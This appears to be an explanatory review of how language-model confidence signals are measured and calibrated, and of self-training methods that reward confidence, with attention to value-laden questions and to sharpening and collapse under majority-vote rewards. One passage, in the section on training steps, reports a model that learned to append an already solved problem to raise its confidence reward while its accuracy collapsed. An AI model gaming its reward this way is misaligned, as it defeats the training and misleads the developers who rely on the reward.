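# Can a language model's confidence guide its self-improvement on value-laden tasks?

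## What counts as a confidence signal, and what is a value-laden task?

A large language model is a program that predicts text and assigns a probability to each prediction. A confidence signal is any number computed from those probabilities, or from the model's outputs, that indicates how sure the model is of an answer. These numbers were long used to show users how far to trust a finished answer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer use, in which the number steers the model and, in some methods, becomes the reward that trains it. Self-training is the process of changing a model's weights (its adjustable parameters) in response to rewards or labels that the model itself produced. It doesn't require a person or an answer key to check each answer.

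Researchers developed confidence-guided self-improvement methods mainly on mathematics, where confident answers are often correct. But people also ask models value-laden questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal or which of two replies is more offensive. Whether confidence can guide training on such questions depends on what the confidence signal measures and what would count as a right answer.

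### Where the probabilities come from

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce an answer, software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature can flatten or sharpen the probabilities before the draw; at temperature 1 they are unchanged. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, and the share of runs that end in a given answer estimates that answer's probability under the model.

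Pretraining first shapes the model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as learning the distribution of language in a large body of text. Training raises the probability of whatever token actually came next, and produces a base model. If one view on euthanasia appears in the text more often than another, the base model will tend to give that view more probability. Pretraining does not check whether the view is right or how many people outside the text hold it.

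Post-training is all training after pretraining, including training on human preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. It usually turns the base model into an assistant, and it can change the model's probabilities a lot. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who optimises for those tests during post-training favours a model that guesses over one that expresses uncertainty.

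### Five ways to measure confidence

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so low entropy means high confidence. The formula is $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, summed over the whole vocabulary. If a model gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 40%, the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. At 95% and 5%, it falls to 0.20. Each position in an answer has its own entropy, so researchers have to average or add the values for a long answer.

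Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer a model generated. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a sequence probability of 0.36. Longer answers tend to score lower because they multiply more factors, so researchers often take the geometric mean, which is 0.6 here. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines a closely related quantity, the average negative log-probability per token, and warns that neither it nor entropy is a probability of being correct without further calibration or grounding.

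Agreement among samples measures confidence by how often a model's answers have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers at temperature 1, use a second model to reduce each to its bare content, and take the share of the most common one as the confidence. If seven out of ten samples reduce to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes this use for classification tasks.

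Agreement and sequence probability can rank two answers in opposite orders. Suppose that on one question the model has three phrasings of the same answer, each with probability 0.3. On another question it has one phrasing of one answer at 0.6 and a rival answer at 0.4. Agreement is higher for the first question's answer (90% against 60%), but sequence probability, without any correction for length, is higher for the second question's top answer (0.6 against 0.3).

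Mutual predictability applies to a whole set of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, show the model every labelled example except one, record how much probability it gives to the missing label, and add up the logarithms over the set:

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

The sum is high when the labels fit one concept that the model has learned. It is also high when every example has the same label, so Wen and colleagues add a penalty for logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true.

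The simplest confidence signal to obtain is verbal confidence, where a prompt asks the model to state its confidence as a number, often from 0 to 100. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possible accounts of what this number reflects. It may be a readout of the same token probabilities that produced the answer, or a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

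Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the prompt can determine whether an answer's token probability looks like a better or worse signal than the model's stated confidence. They tested five open models on four datasets of factual questions, giving 20 settings. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, then measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. Their main measure of ranking was AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). Stated confidence averaged 0.702, while token probability averaged 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC depends only on order, so changing the prompt had changed how the answers ranked. It also raised the average token probability of the same answers from 0.149 to 0.732. When Kim and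 Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

So a claim that a model "is confident" is incomplete unless we know which signal was measured and in what context. All of these numbers come from questions with an answer key, where we can at least check afterwards which signal did better.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, should be correct. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) calls the expected calibration error, or ECE, a widely used summary of the mismatch. It is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence (often ten equal bins), finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number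 of answers in each bin. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the ECE is 5 points.

A confidence signal can have a low ECE and still be useless for telling good answers from bad ones. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar finding on reasoning problems, where methods that are well calibrated across a whole dataset often struggle to separate correct from incorrect reasoning on a single question. This matters a lot for self-training, where many methods compare several answers to the same question.

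The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for Yes scores 0.04 if the outcome is Yes and 0.64 if it is No. If a kind of event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30, so overclaiming worsens the average score even when the favoured answer is usually right. Statisticians call the score strictly proper because every forecast other than the true frequency scores worse on average.

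Base models are well calibrated on many questions with known answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, including general questions and mathematics. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated by the agreement measure. Post-trained models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the pretraining objective. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when 70% of its probability was on one answer, moving some of that probability to other answers would lower its training loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove one step of this argument fully and support the others with weaker theorems and the experiments.

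It seems fair to infer that the same pressure operates on contested questions, where it would pull the probabilities towards the mix of views in the training text. On trivia, most of that text agrees with the answer key, but contested questions such as euthanasia have no answer key.

### Questions without a key

A value-laden task is one whose answer depends on moral, political or cultural judgement, so informed people can still disagree after checking the facts. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and people who disagree can go through the steps until one of them finds the mistake. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems that serve people with differing values, defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would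 agree with it. It defines an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it.

By these definitions, some moral questions have correct answers, because almost nobody disputes them. Disagreement also doesn't always come from values. Dermatologists can disagree about whether a lesion is malignant, for example, and the reason may be an unclear photograph. The same mathematics describes both kinds of disagreement, but an experiment on blurry images tells us little about how a model behaves on abortion. Much of the available evidence comes from work even further from value-laden tasks. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) notes that most work on model uncertainty studies objective settings and uses correctness as its test, and concludes that such methods do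 not carry over directly to subjective tasks.

In a hypothetical public survey, 40% of respondents say Yes when asked whether a city should close its centre to cars. A language model, sampled many times on the same question, answers Yes in 60% of samples. Whether the model is well calibrated depends on what counts as a right answer.

Perhaps the question has a best-supported moral answer, whatever the public thinks. The 60% is then a degree of belief, and the model is calibrated if, over many such questions, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes close to this view in its published guidance for Claude. It compares ethics to open questions in physics or mathematics, and asks for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". On this standard, the survey is at most evidence about the right answer,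 and the 20-point gap in the example is not in itself an error. However, nobody can compute the ECE, because nobody has a list of the right answers.

The remaining standards come from Sorensen and colleagues. They distinguish three forms of pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as a stated population does. Sorensen and colleagues describe such a model as well-calibrated with respect to that population. In the example, the right share of Yes is 40%, so the model overstates Yes by 20 points. This error also worsens its Brier score. Scored against the answers of randomly drawn respondents, the model's forecast of 0.6 has an average Brier score of 0.28, while a forecast of 0.4 would have 0.24. The remaining 0.24 comes from disagreement among the respondents, and no forecast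 can remove it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies this standard to models that grade other models' answers, fitting them to the distribution of human preferences rather than to a single notion of correctness. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model held to this standard will voice harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

Many datasets replace the spread of human annotators' answers with the majority answer and treat that as correct. In the example, this would make No the correct answer and the model wrong. A model can improve when measured against the majority answer while getting worse when measured against the spread. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on artificial data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster of cases. The paper applies temperature scaling, a standard correction that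 makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor. This lowered the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split.

Steerable pluralism asks the model to answer faithfully from a named perspective, such as a nationality, a party or a school of ethics. The example doesn't name one, and whether 60% is a good answer depends on which is chosen. If the perspective is that of the city's cyclists and 65% of them say Yes, the model's 60% is only 5 points off. If it is an ethical theory that gives a definite verdict, the model should give that verdict nearly every time, so 60% is far off even if the verdict is Yes. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) uses this kind of standard on subjective tasks such as judging toxic chatbot conversations. It groups annotations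 by the values behind them and calibrates predictions within each group, because models that ignore the groups are miscalibrated for them.

A model can match the preferences of a whole population but misrepresent the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist that any claim of pluralism state whose preferences count.

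Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, asks the model to present every reasonable answer. With 40% of the public saying Yes and 60% saying No, both answers count as reasonable, so a reply that sets out the case for each passes and a bare "Yes" fails. The size of the majority doesn't affect this result. A model that splits its samples 60 to 40 still gives each user only one side, and Wu and Bodhwani add that high entropy can reflect unsupported uncertainty as easily as real disagreement. Calibration is meaningful here only if the reply also reports how much support each view has, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a remedy for false balance. The reply would then have to report that about 40% of the public says Yes.

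Developers often want several of these at once. In its guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated moral uncertainty and also to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. There is also more than one measure of the model's confidence. The 60% in the example measures agreement among samples, but the same model could attach "90% sure" to every Yes. Someone who cares about the spread of opinion would compare the 60% with the survey, while someone who believes in a best-supported answer might care more about the 90%.

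## How does a model train on its own confidence?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each answer a score, called a reward, and raising the probability of answers that score well. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from an answer key, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. An intrinsic reward instead depends only on the model's own probabilities or samples. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) created a method called Intuitor by changing only the reward in a standard algorithm for training with an answer key.

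### One training step

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. It uses their average score to estimate how good a typical answer would be, so it doesn't need a second model for this.

In Intuitor's main experiments, each step starts with 128 mathematics problems. The model samples seven solutions to each, and software computes a reward $u_i$ for every solution. It then turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how far the solution lies above or below the average of its group:

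$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\text{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of solutions in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Finally, the software changes the weights so that tokens become more likely if their solution has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Advantages further from zero have more effect. GRPO limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point.

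Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem ten times, giving 12 six times and 15 four times. Each 12 gets a reward of 1 because it is the most common answer, and each 15 gets 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 12 has an advantage of +0.82 and each 15 has −1.22. The update makes 12 more likely, even if the right answer is 15. If ten replies to the earlier question about closing a city centre to cars were six Yes and four No, each Yes would likewise get +0.82.

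Only reward differences within a group matter. If all ten answers agree, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes only the penalty. Because the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, small differences can have as much effect as large ones. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0.1 and 0.9.

It also matters which copy of the model computes the confidence. Zhao and colleagues tried computing it with a fixed copy of the starting model. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised the reward while accuracy collapsed. Intuitor therefore recomputes confidence with the current weights.

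### The reward formulas

RENT, the method that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses negative token entropy. It measures the entropy $H(p_t)$ of the model's distribution at each of the $T$ positions in a response and takes the average:

$$R_{\text{RENT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

EM-RL is a close relative. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as one of three entropy-minimisation methods by Agarwal and colleagues; the other two are direct fine-tuning and an adjustment made while the model generates text, with no change to its weights. Yang and colleagues give two versions of EM-RL's reward. One adds up the entropies and the other takes the logarithm of the sequence probability:

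$$r_{\text{tok}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

The choice between a sum and an average affects how long the answers become. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with $r_{\text{seq}}$, which favours short answers, its answers rapidly became shorter and less accurate. They then divided the reward by length and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which began to write overly long answers and also became less accurate.

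Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, reward sequence probability itself. They asked what majority voting implicitly optimises, and settled on the chance that two independent samples are identical:

$$F = \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same response. Their method, RLSC, increases $F$ without GRPO's group comparison. It samples responses from a frozen copy of the model and minimises this loss for each one:

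$$-\big(p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\big)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A response gets more weight if the frozen copy assigned it a higher probability. Li and colleagues found that adding a small constant $\alpha$, such as 0.1, to this weight improved training. But a response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. A constant of 0.1 then makes up practically the whole weight, so all long responses count about equally. This makes it hard to tell how much of RLSC's improvement comes from confidence.

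Intuitor's reward is self-certainty. It compares the model's distribution with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$R_{\text{Intuitor}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

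The majority-vote reward comes from test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. The model answers each question 64 times, software extracts the final answers, and the most frequent one, $\hat{y}$, stands in for the answer key:

$$R_{\text{TTRL}}(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The update uses only 32 of the 64 answers to save computation. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the method for reducing a distribution of answers to one label. A vote of 33 to 31 yields the same label as a vote of 60 to 4. On a contested question, someone comparing the model with a survey would need the discarded vote shares.

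Two-option distributions make the formulas easier to compare. The values below use natural logarithms, so entropy and self-certainty are in units called nats.

| Measure | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower means more confident) | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Self-certainty (higher means more confident) | 0.511 | 0.020 |
| Chance that two samples match | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Suppose a model writes two lines of reasoning about a yes-or-no question on euthanasia. After the first, it gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. After the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. At the point where the model answers, RENT and Intuitor both give the first line of reasoning a higher reward, whether the 0.9 is for Yes or No.

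Entropy and self-certainty behave differently as the distribution becomes more extreme. At 0.99 to 0.01, entropy has fallen to 0.056 and can't go below zero, so the RENT reward can increase only slightly more. Self-certainty has risen to 1.61 and keeps growing without limit as the probability of the less likely option approaches zero.

The two-option case leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens, and self-certainty averages over all of them with equal weight. If the model moves from 0.6/0.4 to 0.9/0.1 on Yes and No and nothing else changes, its self-certainty at that position rises by only about 0.00001, while its entropy falls by 0.35. Intuitor's reward therefore depends mostly on how small the probabilities of all the other tokens are, and only very slightly on how the model divides probability between Yes and No.

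*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that entropy and self-certainty depend on the model's distribution at each position, but not on which token the model then draws. If a model answers a moral question with one word and no reasoning, every reply comes from the same distribution. The Yes and No replies then receive the same reward for that word, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. Sequence probability and majority vote would still favour the more common reply. RENT and Intuitor therefore have to work mainly through the reasoning before an answer.

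One-shot entropy minimisation avoids this limitation by using no rewards. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues treat average token entropy as a loss and adjust the weights directly to reduce it. This can sharpen the model's output distribution even for a one-word reply.

### Results in mathematics

Most of the early experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they tested on problems that were not in the training set and also ran GRPO with an answer key under the same settings. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On MATH500, a set of 500 such problems, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 63.6% with the answer key and to 61.2% with self-certainty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it rose from 67.3% to 82.6%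 with the answer key and to 79.2% with self-certainty. With a majority-vote reward, accuracy reached 63.6% on MATH500 and 82.0% on GSM8K. The answer key therefore beat self-certainty by 2.4 and 3.4 points, but it matched the majority vote on MATH500 and beat it by only 0.6 points on GSM8K.

Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train models on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. LLaMA-3.1-8B, an assistant model from Meta, went from 4.6% to 10.0%. TTRL raised accuracy above that of the model's initial majority answers, even though the model learned from its own votes. TTRL takes a new vote at every step, and in the run that Zuo and colleagues tracked, the vote and single answers both became more accurate.

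Prabhudesai and colleagues also used RENT to train on the test questions without answers, except on GSM8K, which has a separate training set. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant model's score rose from 11.0% to 27.0%, compared with 17.2% for their run of TTRL. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that lead is about three more correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods scored within three points of each other.

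Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem for ten steps, and its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and code rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. Choosing the problem still required an answer key, because they looked for one that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. One problem that met their criteria asks for the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. Using a different random seed, with all other settings the same, could change the average mathematics score by as much as a factor of two.

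Four of these papers report MATH500 results for the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Questions used for training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL (Zuo and colleagues) | MATH500, without answers | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| RLSC (Li and colleagues) | AIME 2024, without answers | 51.4% | 72.6% |
| One-shot entropy minimisation (Gao and colleagues) | one problem | 53.0% | 78.8% |
| RENT (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | MATH500, without answers | 65.2% | 82.7% |

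Papers report scores from 46.7% to 65.2% for the same untrained model on the same 500 problems. They use different prompts, sampling settings and answer-extraction software, and a model can lose many points by putting a correct answer in the wrong place. Some of the improvement from training must therefore come from learning the expected format. Prabhudesai and colleagues checked this by rewarding the model only for correct format. Its score rose to 74.9%, a gain more than half as large as RENT's. The remaining 7.8 points of RENT's gain are better evidence that rewarding confidence improves mathematical reasoning.

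Gains were also smaller or absent in models that started out weaker at mathematics. One-shot entropy minimisation raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's average score only from 23.6% to 24.3%, and Intuitor left a LLaMA base model near zero on MATH. Zhao and colleagues suspect the model couldn't follow the chat format.

### Beyond mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics also improves programming. On LiveCodeBench, which runs a model's programs against tests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 9.3% before training, 15.3% after Intuitor, and 8.5% after GRPO with an answer key. They argue that self-certainty rewards the whole line of reasoning, whereas an answer key rewards only the result. But at 7 and 14 billion parameters, the two methods scored within one point of each other on this benchmark.

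Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four confidence rewards with GRPO, which got its reward from running the programs against tests. The confidence rewards were token entropy, self-certainty, average log-probability, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. With token entropy, the model scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, slightly more than the 15.4% it scored with GRPO at step 100. But scores with all four confidence rewards then levelled off or fell, and the score with self-certainty was down to 9.3% by step 200. They also tried confidence training as a first stage before GRPO. After 50 steps on self-certainty and 40 on GRPO, the model scored 15.1%, about the same as with GRPO alone. The first stage could therefore save some of the work of writing tests, but it didn't improve the result.

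They left out majority voting because two programs with different code can do the same thing, which is hard to establish without running them. Two essays on euthanasia can likewise make the same argument in different words, and essays can't be run to check. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) offers a partial solution called EMPO, which groups answers by meaning and rewards those in the larger groups. It also discards questions on which the model's answers are too scattered, on the grounds that such answers are likely to be unreliable. This filter seems sensible for mathematics, but on value-laden tasks it could remove the questions on which the model comes closest to reflecting real disagreement.

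Entropy-based rewards don't need groups. Prabhudesai and colleagues count this as an advantage over voting, which can't handle long free-form responses, but their experiments used only questions with a definite answer.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions on which another model judges the replies, is the closest these papers come to a subjective test. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a correction for length. Before training on mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 won 8.5% of comparisons. It won 20.6% after training with Intuitor and 17.5% after training with ordinary GRPO. A smaller LLaMA model did better with ordinary GRPO (13.6%) than with Intuitor (12.4%). These scores reflect what GPT-4.1 prefers in a reply. They don't show whether the model's views on contested questions changed, or whether the judge's preferences match those of any population.

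### The assumption that confidence goes with correctness

Gao and colleagues state the shared assumption that correct answers generally have lower entropy than incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues break this assumption into two conditions. The model must already give a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the kind of question used in training. Where both conditions hold, Yang and colleagues interpret the reported gains in mathematics and code as the result of drawing out abilities the model already had.

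Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together during training on two mathematics benchmarks. This is limited evidence, since they were training the model to increase its confidence, and a rise in both averages doesn't show that the more confident of two answers is usually correct. They also measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy before training. It was positive for most ways of selecting tokens and clearly higher near the end of the response than at the start. Surprisingly, it was low for the tokens of the final answer alone. That would be a concern for multiple-choice moral questions, where researchers often measure only those tokens.

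Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty on MATH500 was significantly higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, and that the gap was larger after training with Intuitor than after GRPO with an answer key. Jin and colleagues found the opposite on code. Training on self-certainty made the model more confident in right and wrong programs alike, and confidence was a better guide to correctness in the model trained with tests. So even among tasks with an answer key, a signal that indicates correctness in one domain may not do so in another.

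Majority voting relies on a similar assumption, that the most common answer is usually right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that this can fail on complex problems, where the majority may reflect a systematic bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the field has lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence can also make their entropy-based method, RENT, "fail catastrophically" and that using it in the real world without safeguards could be dangerous.

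Yang and colleagues mention uses of confidence rewards in mathematics, code, online shopping and tasks that combine images with text, none of which is a moral or political task. Their second condition would also be hard to check on such a task. In mathematics, researchers can hold back an answer key and then check whether the confident solutions were correct, as Zhao and colleagues did. They would first have to settle what counts as correct for the question about cars in the city centre.

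## Why does training on confidence strengthen existing preferences?

When ten replies about closing a city centre to cars split six to four, a majority-vote reward makes Yes more likely. At the next step the model starts with a higher share of Yes, so Yes is even more likely to win the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this repetition leads. They call the process sharpening, because it moves probability towards the answers that the model already preferred. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check against a known answer.)

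Their derivation never refers to the right answer, so it applies to moral questions as well as to arithmetic. However, neither He and colleagues nor the other researchers discussed below trained a model on a value-laden task. They tested models only on mathematics and other questions with an answer key.

### What one full step does

This kind of training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

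$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over answers $y$ to a question $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for moving away from the reference.

At the best possible $\pi$, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires the quantity $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ to be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum:

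$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for answers that match the vote and 1 for the rest. If $p$ is the majority answer's share under the reference model, its new share $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

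One full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever that answer is.

If $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. For a model that says Yes 60% of the time, the odds of Yes rise from 1.5 to 4.1, so it now says Yes 80% of the time. The step stops there because 80% gives the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. Staying at 60% gives a reward of 0.60 and no penalty. Always saying Yes gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.51, for a net of 0.49. At 80%, the reward is 0.80 and the penalty is 0.09, for a net of 0.71.

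He and colleagues then make the updated model the reference for the next step. In the earlier example, 40% of the public said Yes. If Yes keeps winning the vote, the model moves further from the public each time:

| Full steps | Odds of Yes | Share of Yes | Gap to the public's 40% | Average Brier score against the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 20 points | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 40 points | 0.40 |
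| 2 | 11.1 | 0.92 | 52 points | 0.51 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 0.97 | 57 points | 0.56 |

The same steps would also move a model away from the public's views if it began by matching them perfectly. If 60% of the public said Yes, the gap between the model and the public would grow from zero to 37 points.

The share rises above 80% here only because the reference moves. If the penalty always referred to the original model, the formula would give 80% at every step. A fixed reference can therefore limit sharpening, but only if $\beta$ is large enough. He and colleagues tested a penalty with $\beta = 0.005$, for which the formula gives a limit for Yes that is indistinguishable from 100%. Their main experiments had no penalty. The figures for $\beta = 1$ show the direction of the change, but real training can be faster or slower.

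### From a small lead to a unanimous answer

In practice, each update covers only part of the distance to the optimum. He et al. analyze a model that takes many such steps with a majority-vote reward. They assume that the same answer wins the vote at every step and that its share rises each time, and prove that its share then converges to 1. Responses that give this answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, and all others disappear.

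Suppose a model says Yes because of air quality in 45% of its replies and Yes because of road safety in 15%. In the limit of training, it gives the first reason 75% of the time and the second 25%, and it never says No. Someone who asked the question repeatedly would see both reasons, but always the same answer.

The theorem states that the remaining share of other answers shrinks geometrically, at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that this exact rate holds only if every step reaches the optimum. If each step covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the remaining share eventually shrinks by this factor per step:

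$$1 - \eta\,\big(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 0.37 for full steps and 0.94 for steps that cover a tenth of the distance. With the smaller steps, going from 60% to 97% takes about 40 steps instead of three. The proof also assumes that every step covers at least some fixed minimum fraction of the distance. Without this assumption, the share could rise forever and still level off at, for example, 80%.

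He et al. checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step. At the start, the most common answer to each problem made up between 7% and 15% of the samples. It stayed the most common throughout training, and after 50 steps it made up more than 98% of the samples on all four problems. So the "majority" answer here can be one that is only slightly more common than its rivals. If an open moral question behaved the same way, a position that started as the most common with only one reply in fifteen could end up in nearly all of them.

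The theorem covers only majority voting. For rewards that rise with an answer's own probability, He and colleagues sketch a proof, and they note that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fill part of this gap by proving that rewarding low token entropy amounts to minimising the model's average entropy. Rewarding self-certainty or average log-probability also reduces entropy if every option at every position has its own adjustable parameter. Real networks share parameters between options, so these results are only a guide. Entropy can also fall while the model's opinions stay as varied as before. Self-certainty barely depends on how a model divides its probability between Yes and No, so training on it might make the wording uniform well before the verdict.

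### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They based the reward on a vote among eight samples. At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of the same model trained with an answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, as the model's samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

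They varied the sampling temperature, the batch settings, the penalty and the number of samples, and tried five different confidence rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. A penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Taking more samples per problem made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for the whole first pass.

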